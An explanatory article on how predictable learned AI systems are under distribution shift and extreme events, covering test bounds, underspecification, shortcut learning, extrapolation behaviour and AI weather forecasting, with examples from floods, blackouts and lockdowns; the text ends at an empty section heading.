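# Predictability of AI Behaviour in Novel and Extreme Conditions

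## What counts as a novel or extreme condition?

Artificial intelligence systems that learn from examples, such as weather models, driverless cars and language models, can do well in every condition their developers tested and still fail in a new one. Research on predictability concerns how well people can forecast where these systems will fail, how often, and how badly. Floods, blackouts and record heat get much of the attention because people depend heavily on working systems during such events and little test data exists for them.

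A condition can be novel because of its scale, even when each part of it is familiar. When a traffic light loses power, drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes driverless taxis that follow the same rule and occasionally request a confirmation check before going on. If every signal in a district loses power at once, the rule for each junction stays the same, but queues at one junction block the next, police officers direct traffic by hand, and all the cars send their requests within the same few hours. According to Waymo, the confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages but produced a backlog in December 2025, when a large part of San Francisco lost power and the cars encountered thousands of dark signals in one day.

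### Training data, tests and design limits

Developers of a learning system collect examples, such as street images, decades of weather observations or text, and adjust the system until its outputs fit them. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the situations those examples came from. Frequency matters because a system can learn little about snow from a collection with a million clear mornings and four snowstorms. Developers usually keep some examples back and test the finished system on them. These held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a good score is evidence about further situations of the same sort in the same proportions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the premise behind this practice as the closed-world assumption, which holds that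 training, test and working data are all independent draws from one distribution.

The support of a distribution is the set of situations that can occur under it. The term out-of-distribution applies to situations outside the support of the training distribution, which never appear in the training data, and to situations inside it that are so rare that the system has learned almost nothing about them.

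Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Two kinds of shift can be defined using p(x), which is how often an input x occurs, and p(y|x), which is how likely each answer y is to be correct for that input. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night, when the images are darker but the correct labels are the same. They also list blurred cameras, a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, and rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated as causes of covariate shift. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning,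 gives both definitions and adds that even perfect behaviour on the range of inputs covered by training need not constrain behaviour outside it.

The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift breaks down outside the support of the training distribution. If an input had no chance of occurring in training, p(y|x) is undefined there under that distribution, so nobody can tell whether the rule relating inputs to outputs has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined when the two supports differ. It proposes a substitute that researchers can estimate from samples, but they have no samples of a disaster before it happens.

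Engineers of automated vehicles also specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend a driving system to work, such as place, weather and road type. The definition comes from the vehicle-engineering standard SAE J3016, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's national standards body, repeats it with notes on geography and time of day. The training data may not match this domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare sign can be inside it even though the model may never have learned it from the few training images that show it. Tuning can also leave the model unable to recognise a particular sign, because the settings with the best overall score sometimes fail on that sign. A car can therefore encounter something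 out-of-distribution while still within its operational design domain.

### Three kinds of novelty

Whether a situation is novel depends on both the system and the world. In the car industry, rare and difficult driving situations are called corner cases. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero. By this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once developers add suitable examples of it to the training set. The paper offers the definition in response to lists of difficult scenes based on human intuition. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although certain BMW and Daimler systems operate only in traffic jams. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for adaptable software agents, also treats novelty as relative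 to the agent and recognises that a new feature of the world may be irrelevant to the agent's task.

SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, defined novel situations as those that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023). *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) formally defines eight levels of novelty, from single objects up to whole environments and events. A coarser division is enough to identify whether the training data lack a value, a combination or a category.

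A known quantity can take a value that nobody has recorded. On 27 September 2024, during Hurricane Helene, the French Broad River flooded Asheville, North Carolina. The hydrograph in the United States Geological Survey's *Hurricane Helene flooding on French Broad River in Asheville, North Carolina* shows a provisional record of 24.67 feet at the agency's gauge there. The old record had stood for about a century. *Helene broke century-old flood records across Southeast* (Yachnin, 2024) reported at least 34 flood records from the storm across five states. In such a flood, a model that predicts river height from rainfall has to extrapolate, producing an output for inputs beyond the range of its training data. The instruments and units are still the right ones, but the training data contain no example of the river at that height, with water spreading through streets that are normally dry. Heat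 can also pass the recorded range. *The U.S. just had its hottest summer on record, NOAA says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that average temperatures across the United States reached a record between June and August 2026. An extreme event that is physically plausible but absent from the record is called a gray swan.

In other cases, every element is familiar and only the combination, place or number is new. The district-wide blackout is one example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) lists others, including a tree that a storm has thrown across a city street and a demonstration that fills the road with people. A perception model may have learned to recognise trees and people well. Checking each quantity separately can miss the problem, because every reading may stay within its usual range. Developers also cannot collect every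 combination, since twenty conditions that are each either present or absent give 1,048,576 of them. Schmidt and colleagues built a test for one combination, fog and unexpected obstacles on the road, by adding artificial fog to an existing set of images.

The remaining kind is an object that never appeared in the training data. Breitenstein and colleagues give the example of a bear in the middle of a residential street. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, so if none of them covers bears, every answer it can give is wrong. Schmidt and colleagues use probabilities to distinguish this from changes such as fog. The picture with the bear looks ordinary as a whole, but its correct label has almost no probability in the training data, whereas fog makes the whole picture unusual even though every label in it is known. The distinction is not always sharp. A model that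 relies on where objects usually stand may treat a tree lying in the road as an unknown object, while a model that ignores position recognises it as a tree.

Whether a situation is novel does not settle whether it is dangerous. Breitenstein and colleagues describe a railway crossing with open gates, which the perception system has never seen but the car can cross safely. Overtaking a cyclist is common in training data but can still end in a collision. A condition can also be extreme without being novel. A hurricane is extreme, but a weather model may have learned from many hurricanes, while the piles of snow that residents see every February can be new to a car trained only in a warm climate.

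### Why a disaster brings several shifts together

Test engineers can change one condition while holding the rest steady, but in a disaster many conditions change together. Because these changes have a common cause, they are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities does not give the probability that they all occur.

During Helene, for example, river gauges began to fail as the rivers rose past their records. On the day of the Asheville flood, USGS's *Water Resources of the United States* (2024) listed more than ten gauges in the area as damaged or under water. USGS later reported that floodwater, wind or debris had destroyed or damaged many gauges, and that field crews in North Carolina needed indirect measurements of the flow at more than 40 sites. A flood model that reads such gauges receives unprecedented values from some and nothing from others. Developers who later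 train a model on the event may find the record incomplete near the flood's peak, where they need it most.

Networks also failed. The *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Helene* (2024), from the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, lists 707 of 1,452 cell sites (48.7 percent) in the affected North Carolina counties as out of service on 1 October, five days after landfall. The day before, 54.0 percent were out. In Yancey County, 20 of 22 sites were out. Companies attributed 338 of the state's outages to loss of power, 303 to broken connections with the rest of the network, and three to physical damage. The FCC cautions that a site outage does not necessarily mean lost service, since neighbouring sites overlap and operators bring in temporary equipment. Still, a machine that needs remote help can lose it because of a fault many miles away, even when its own hardware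 is working.

People also behave differently, and the lockdowns of 2020 are an unusually well-measured case. EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) fitted such a model to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 percent between September 2019 and 15 March 2020, rose to 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown (16 March to 15 April), and was 3.12 percent from then until 7 June.

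The model kept predicting too much demand. Businesses had closed, people stayed at home, and consumption on every day of the week began to follow a pattern like a Saturday's. Bad weather forecasts cannot explain the errors, because the researchers gave the model the actual temperatures, and the calendar was ordinary. Demand on a mild Tuesday was now lower than on earlier mild Tuesdays going back to 2012. This makes the change largely a concept shift, although recent demand, one of the model's inputs, had also fallen.

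Obvious fixes had mixed success. Treating every day as a Saturday gave an error of 6.09 percent in the first month, worse than leaving the model alone, because it predicted too little demand. Italy had locked down a week before France, and a correction based on Italian data cut the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. The correction then became less accurate because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. A version that updated itself from incoming data, with a break set by hand at the start of lockdown, reduced the error to 2.73 percent in the first month and 1.62 percent afterwards. The Saturday model was still useful in a weighted mixture of forecasts, because its underestimates offset the overestimates of the others. The mixture had an error of 2.54 percent in the first month.

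*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) describes a break in Portugal similar to the French one, with demand in 2020 generally lower and smoother than in the three years before. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports that the break in French and German demand remained hard to capture even with a model that was given the lockdown dates after the fact.

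Many copies of one system can also run into the same problem at the same time. Suppose each of a thousand self-driving cars needs human help once every thousand hours, at unrelated times. The operator then receives about one request an hour and can plan its staffing around that. A blackout can produce hundreds of requests within a few minutes, even though no car has become worse at driving. The average rate on ordinary days does not predict such a surge.

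### What one might want to predict

A forecast can concern a system's exact output, its failure rate, its worst outcome, or only whether it will stop safely. Some of these can be much harder to predict than others, even for the same system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes part of this distinction by separating a system's full behaviour from what it calls validity indicators, which are measurable results such as correctness or safety.

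A system's exact output is sometimes easy to predict. Anyone with the inputs and coefficients of a fixed electricity model can compute its forecast. This would not have helped in March 2020, because the unknown was actual demand. A language model's exact words are often hard to predict, but users seldom need to predict them. They may care a good deal about whether the answer will be correct.

Systems with the same average performance can fail under different conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* imagines six driving systems that all average 62.5 percent. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, and another's depend on how foggy the weather is. Predicting the results of two more requires both facts, and for the last two neither fact gives a simple pattern. The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor within a given budget can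 achieve. Some of that error may be impossible to remove. A forecaster who knows that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time still cannot know the result of the next toss. The 62.5 percent average also assumes a particular mix of roads and weather, so if fog becomes more common, it no longer holds for a system that is sensitive to fog. Users can still get good service from an unreliable system if they know its validity envelope, the conditions under which they can expect it to work.

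Estimating the worst outcome requires a search, because an average gives little information about it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests running a predictor over a large set of imagined journeys and looking for the worst, but the result depends on which journeys the set includes and on whether the predictor remains accurate in unfamiliar conditions. An operator might know its accident rate per million miles quite precisely but have no comparable figure for the most harm its fleet could do in one night.

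Whether a system will stop safely is a narrower question. In the University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a vehicle whose design conditions no longer hold reaches a safe state by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimum risk condition. Both are fallbacks, meaning what a system does when it cannot continue normally. If a car detects a flood and pulls over in time, nobody has to predict how it would have driven through the water. Detection is the weak point because, as Hodge and colleagues note, it is not simple to tell when a system has left its design domain in a complex environment. The stop must also suit the circumstances. One car waiting at a dark junction may do little harm, but fifty can block an ambulance. A weather model has no comparable fallback, so forecasters have to decide for themselves when to set its output aside.

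## Why can a system that passes its tests fail badly somewhere new?

EDF's error figures from before the French lockdown were correct, but they measured its model's performance under a distribution that then changed. The guarantee from a held-out test also applies only while the distribution stays the same.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on n held-out cases and counts each answer as right or wrong. The share of wrong answers is the observed error rate. The true error rate is the share the classifier would get wrong over an unlimited supply of cases from the same distribution. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

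P(|observed error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95 percent confidence, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a classifier makes 200 mistakes in those cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3.4 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the subject of the task, so it applies equally to street images and medical records.

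The inequality holds only if the cases are independent draws and the developer settles on the model before seeing them. If she tries a hundred versions on the same cases and keeps the best, part of that version's score is luck. Most importantly, the result applies only to future cases from the same distribution, and only to average accuracy across them. A condition that makes up one in 10,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a test of 10,000, and a system that always fails in that condition loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

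### What "arbitrarily poorly" means

Two functions can agree on every tested input and differ by any amount outside the tested range. Let f(x) = 2x for every x. Let g(x) = 2x for x up to 10, and g(x) = 2x + c(x − 10)/2 above 10, where c can be any number. Tests on inputs from 0 to 10 give the same results for both functions, but at 12, f gives 24 and g gives 24 + c.

Suppose a model trained on inputs from 0 to 10 has learned f exactly. It will make no errors on 10,000 fresh inputs from that range, or on ten million. At 12, the model is still right if the true relation is f, but it is wrong by 1,000 if the true relation is g with c = 1,000. Because f and g agree from 0 to 10, no test in that range can show which one is true.

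Researchers sometimes say that a model can perform arbitrarily poorly outside its training distribution. This means that for any size of error, there is a possible relation that agrees with all the test data and gives the model at least that much error in the new condition. If error has a maximum, as with a classifier that can be wrong at most 100 percent of the time, it means that the error could reach that maximum. The phrase does not mean that the model will do badly or that its outputs are random. The model above always gives 24 at 12, but the test does not show whether 24 is close to the true value.

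An engineer can bound the model's error only by adding an assumption from outside the test data. If the engineer knows that the true output never falls as the input rises, and never rises by more than 3 for each unit of input, then the truth at 12 lies between 20 and 26 and the model is wrong by at most 4. This bound is valid only if the limit on the slope still holds in the new condition. A limit measured while a river was within its banks may not hold once the river overflows.

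David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem: if every possible way of assigning correct answers to inputs is given equal weight, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside the training set. For example, ten unseen yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of correct answers, and any set of predictions gets five right on average across them, so an algorithm that learns carefully from its training examples does no better than one that makes the opposite predictions.

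The usual objection to the theorem is that its equal weighting is unrealistic. If all assignments were equally likely, systems would score near 50 percent on held-out tests. Real systems score far above that, so the answers in the tested range do follow patterns that the systems can learn. The theorem still matters for a new condition, because the test does not show that those patterns continue there. Every learning algorithm selects some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This tendency is its inductive bias, and whether a system succeeds beyond its data depends on how well the bias suits the world.

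### Bounds that include the new condition

If test results alone set no bound, one can ask what extra information would. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave the best-known answer for classifiers. Leaving out the allowance for limited samples, it is:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source is the training distribution and the target is the new one. The term d measures how much their inputs differ, based on disagreements between models in the class. Any two models disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair, so half of d lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. It is large when no model in the class has low error on both distributions,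 as can happen after a concept shift.

Developers can estimate the source error before deployment with a held-out test. Estimating d requires inputs from the new condition but not the correct answers, so a flood forecaster could begin once unusual gauge readings arrived. Estimating λ also requires the correct answers, which may come only after the event. People who rely on the bound in advance therefore have to assume that λ is small, that is, that some model they could have trained would work in both conditions. In the toy example, f and g never disagree between 0 and 10 and always disagree at 12, so half of d equals 1, and the bound allows any error rate up to 100 percent.

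Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use a simpler bound in a study of language models:

test error ≤ observed error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one case, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and the last term is a one-sided margin related to Hoeffding's. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. Because Δ compares inputs together with their correct answers, it accounts for a change in the underlying rule and the bound needs no λ, but estimating Δ also requires correct answers from the new condition. If the distributions share no support, Δ equals 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The paper uses training error as the observed error, but the last term is valid in this form only for a model fixed before the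 cases were drawn, so held-out error is safer.

A more useful bound applies when the new condition could already occur in training and has only become more common. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) applies it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its internal settings. If no task is more than k times as frequent in the new distribution as in training, the average error is at most k times the old one. A system with an error rate of 0.1 percent could therefore reach at most 2 percent if no situation became more than twenty times as common. If the new distribution includes a situation that had no chance of occurring in training, k is infinite. The paper also found that training on a distribution with heavier tails, meaning more unusual tasks, improved results on distant tasks but worsened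 them on ordinary ones.

### Many models that pass the same test

In the toy example, f and g tie because the tests stop at 10. Ordinary training produces similar ties. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

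The paper's simplest illustration is a simulated epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 1.2 and D is 1. Under the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 percent. In the paper's simulation, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Their predictions depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

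Neural networks start training from arbitrary values, which a computer generates from a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and changed only the seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested the copies on artificially damaged versions of the same photographs. Under the strongest pixelation, average accuracy was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on the ordinary test. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the damaged ones.

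An average can also hide disagreement over individual cases. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, the copies all scored close to 26 percent. But pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 50.9 percent of the pictures, compared with 24.5 percent for ImageNet pictures of the same categories. More training data improved accuracy but left much of the variation between copies. Thirty versions of a larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, averaged 46.2 percent under a severe change of contrast, while ResNet-50 scored 9.1 percent. Their standard deviation on that test was still 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

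The seed explains the differences between the 50 copies of ResNet-50, but not the fall they all shared, from about 76 percent to about 20. A developer who trains several copies and compares them can see how much their results vary, but copies with similar results may still share a fault.

The same paper also tested ten models that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random values at the start of their final stage of training. Their ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. A statistical test put the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance at 0.007. Two of the models assigned similarly accurate probabilities on the four familiar camera types but behaved quite differently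 on the fifth. A new camera is an ordinary change for a clinic, though this test was small and covered only one new camera type.

The problem persists in more recent medical work. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, survival never improves as the cancer stage rises. A neural network and a model built from decision trees, trained on the same data, both broke this rule, and in different ways. When the team surveyed clinicians and built the expected directions into the tree model as constraints, its performance did not suffer. This suggests that fitting the data did not require the odd behaviour, which was an arbitrary result of the training procedure.

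### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. D'Amour and colleagues describe an example from earlier research, a skin cancer classifier that came to rely on surgical ink. Doctors often draw on the skin around a spot that worries them, so ink goes together with cancer in a collection of clinical photographs. Relying on ink also works on held-out photographs from the same collection, because they contain the same ink. But when people use the classifier to help decide whether a spot is suspicious, no doctor has marked the spot yet, so the shortcut fails.

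Retraining with another seed would not remove this shortcut. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the model with the best test score has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as distinct from cases where a model without the shortcut would score just as well. They found one such case in BERT, an early language model, when it was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that follow from each other tend to share many words, but a model that relies on shared words would wrongly conclude that "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer". The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT with different seeds, and all of them scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the matched version of the standard test. Their results varied widely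 on a stress test in which shared words no longer indicated the answer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 0.27.

### How neural networks extrapolate

Many different answers could be correct outside the range of the data, but the trained model's behaviour there is more constrained. Training produces one of the functions that fit the data, and which one it produces tends to follow regular patterns. Researchers who understand these patterns can predict the model's output in a new condition even if they do not know the correct answer.

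*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies feedforward networks, the simplest kind, built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network can fit a curve by combining many of these kinks. The number of kinks is finite, so the output must follow a straight line beyond the last one. Xu and colleagues showed that this happens close to the training data. They proved that in a very wide two-layer network, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the outputs beyond the training range.

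The size of the error outside the training range depends on the true relation between input and output. Suppose a network has learned x² on inputs up to 10 and, beyond that, continues in a straight line at the slope it had at 10. At 12 it gives 140 where the correct value is 144. At 20 it gives 300 instead of 400, and at 100 it gives 1,900 instead of 10,000. The error grows without limit as the input increases, even though the network's behaviour is quite predictable.

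The network can still learn the true relation everywhere if that relation is itself linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input fixed during training, or let some inputs take only negative values, the errors beyond the data became much larger. They connect this to photograph collections in which camels appear only in deserts, so the data lack some combinations of features. Networks with other kinds of units extrapolated well when the units' shape resembled the true relation. A two-layer network with quadratic units continued a quadratic curve correctly, but a four-layer one did not.

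Designers can also build the difficult part of a task into the network. Finding the shortest route between two places means adding up distances and taking the smallest total. If the network is designed to take the smallest total, its learned parts only have to add, which is a linear operation. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks, which operate on sets of connected points, could handle larger graphs than any in training when designed this way. However, the designers have to know the structure of the task beforehand, and for an unprecedented disaster they may not.

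Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of each digit, that means giving every digit the same probability. For a model that predicts a quantity, it is the average in the training data. The drift appeared across eight datasets, several kinds of network and three ways of scoring errors during training.

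Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by learned weights and usually adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a small set of patterns that the training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage and found that the accumulated biases alone produced nearly the best answer a model could give if it had to give the same answer to every input.

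The drift does not always occur. Images deliberately altered to fool a network produced stronger signals than normal images did and pushed its outputs further from the constant. In a model that estimates age from a face, blurring the picture caused the expected drift, but adding random specks raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, which would be a shortcut of the kind described above.

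Whether a drift towards the average is safe depends on what the output controls. Kang and colleagues scored a ten-category image classifier by giving one point for a correct answer, minus four for a wrong one and zero for declining to answer. A blind guess then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best single response to use for every picture is to decline. A network trained to predict these points declined more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which cannot decline, kept guessing. A river-height model that drifted towards the average would forecast an ordinary level during a record flood. Some AI weather models similarly cap their forecasts of record heat.

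The two findings can both hold, because the studies moved inputs away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues, who found outputs that rise in a straight line without limit, made the numbers larger. Kang and colleagues, who found a drift towards a constant, mostly kept pixel values within their normal range and made the pictures stranger, with noise, rotation or a different artistic style. A flood can do both at once, by sending a gauge past its record and filling a camera image with unfamiliar shapes. Anyone who wants to use these regularities in advance has to know which kind of change the new condition will bring.

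### Large pretrained models

Large language models and image models train on so much material that it is hard to say what lies outside it. A common proposal is to set the boundary at the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For points on a map, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) claims that language models trained to predict the next word cannot extrapolate beyond this hull, and advises scientists not to trust numerical data a model generates for configurations outside it.

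*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that when inputs have many dimensions, most test points fall outside the hull of the training data. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 1,000 independent features. A new example from the same distribution has about a 0.2 percent chance of falling above or below all the training values on any given feature. It has about an 86 percent chance of doing so on at least one feature, which is enough to put it outside the hull. If models failed whenever this happened, they would also fail most of their ordinary held-out tests.

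A small experiment also counts against the strong form of the claim. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated the values of three bell-shaped curves at inputs far larger than those in the main tests. For all three, it gave values near zero, as the formula requires, instead of continuing the local trend of the two points it was given. Bell curves were presumably common in the model's training text, so the shape was familiar even though the numbers were new.

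Results are more mixed for new combinations of familiar parts. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on letter-string puzzles with two operations. One replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end. Training covered the letter change done twice and the two operations in either order, but not the move done twice. The models got every answer right on the combinations covered in training. On the double move, they wrote out the correct steps but gave the right final answer in only 0.01 percent of cases. They learned the double move quickly when it made up just 0.015 percent of the data in further training.

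Yet *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports nearly perfect results on combinations that could not have occurred in training. Its models learned from prompts that each used one of three cosine waves, and then handled mixtures of all three. According to the paper, this worked because the mixtures lie in the span of the training data, which means they can be built by adding scaled copies of the training examples. When training used only one of the waves, the models failed on mixtures. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a similar threshold. Once training covered a wide enough range of directions in the space of tasks, performance reached its best level on directions outside that range too. These results may look so different from those of Zhao and colleagues because adding waves together is a much simpler kind of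 combination than carrying out steps in order.

Further training can also extend what a model does, within limits. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 steps to solve, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps also improved results on problems of 15 to 20 steps, which neither stage of training had included. Reinforcement learning on problems within the original range brought no such gain. A problem counted as solved if any one of 128 attempts was correct, which is a much lower standard than a system must meet when it has to act on its first attempt.

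Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the first stage of training included a second story setting with the same underlying arithmetic. Later practice carried the skill over to that setting, even for the longest problems, when the setting made up 1 percent of the first-stage data, but not when it made up 0.1 percent or was absent. Such a threshold is hard to use in practice because outsiders, and often developers themselves, do not know whether a given rare condition makes up 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the relevant part of a web-scale collection.

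Some researchers reply that breadth of training largely removes the problem. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models learn representations, argues that pretraining datasets are so large that a test example is very unlikely to be missing from them. If so, the remaining difficulty is that familiar situations may become more or less frequent, and the bound with the factor k is finite for such changes. On this view, much of what looks like extrapolation in large models is interpolation, which means filling gaps between examples they have already seen.

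CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, became known for recognising objects in renditions such as sketches and paintings, and researchers often described this as out-of-distribution success. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested that description in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They found that renditions made up at least 7.9 percent of a standard web collection of about 200 million images. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images, with renditions filtered out, and another on a random sample of the same size from the collection. The two did about equally well on natural photographs, with 39.7 and 37.0 percent correct. On carefully checked sets of renditions, the model trained without them scored 17.8 percent and the other 39.6 percent.

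More than half of the apparent extrapolation in this comparison therefore came from having seen sketches and paintings before. The reply is right about much of what large models do, but it is little reason for confidence in conditions that the web does not contain. The web has many photographs of floods, but there are no readings from a river at a height it has never reached. Broad training data still helped the filtered model somewhat, which did much better than guessing, and models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score.

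Developers who cannot find out what the training data cover can use stress tests, but success on one may be weak evidence of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly measured two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, on several out-of-distribution test sets during further training. After removing the part of each score that ordinary accuracy could explain, they found no overall trend in how scores on different test sets changed relative to each other. Whether two scores rose and fell together or moved in opposite directions depended strongly on the model. D'Amour and colleagues had seen something similar in their 100 versions of BERT, whose results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related. Ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy in some new conditions, but a model that handles misspelled text well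 may still handle negation poorly.

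## How well do AI weather models forecast record-breaking events?

Weather is unusually good for testing learned systems in new conditions, because local records fall in thousands of places every year and forecasting centres archive their models' predictions. Researchers have used these archives, along with deliberately incomplete training sets, to test whether AI weather models still work outside the range of their training data. The results published in 2026 seem to contradict each other, partly because the studies compared different kinds of forecast.

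### Learned and physics-based forecasts

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and repeatedly solves equations for how air moves, warms and carries moisture. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells and approximates anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

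A learned model has no such equations. Its developers train a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its current state. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own output as the next input. The training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. Learned models therefore depend on physics-based ones, which also generally supply their starting conditions, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out.

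Learned models forecast ordinary weather very well. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, a physics-based model, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. These measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so record-breaking days hardly affect them. The equations in a physics-based model are assumed rather than learned from data, and they apply at 45 °C just as they do at 25 °C, but a learned model has to get its behaviour at 45 °C from examples.

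### Cyclones removed from the training data

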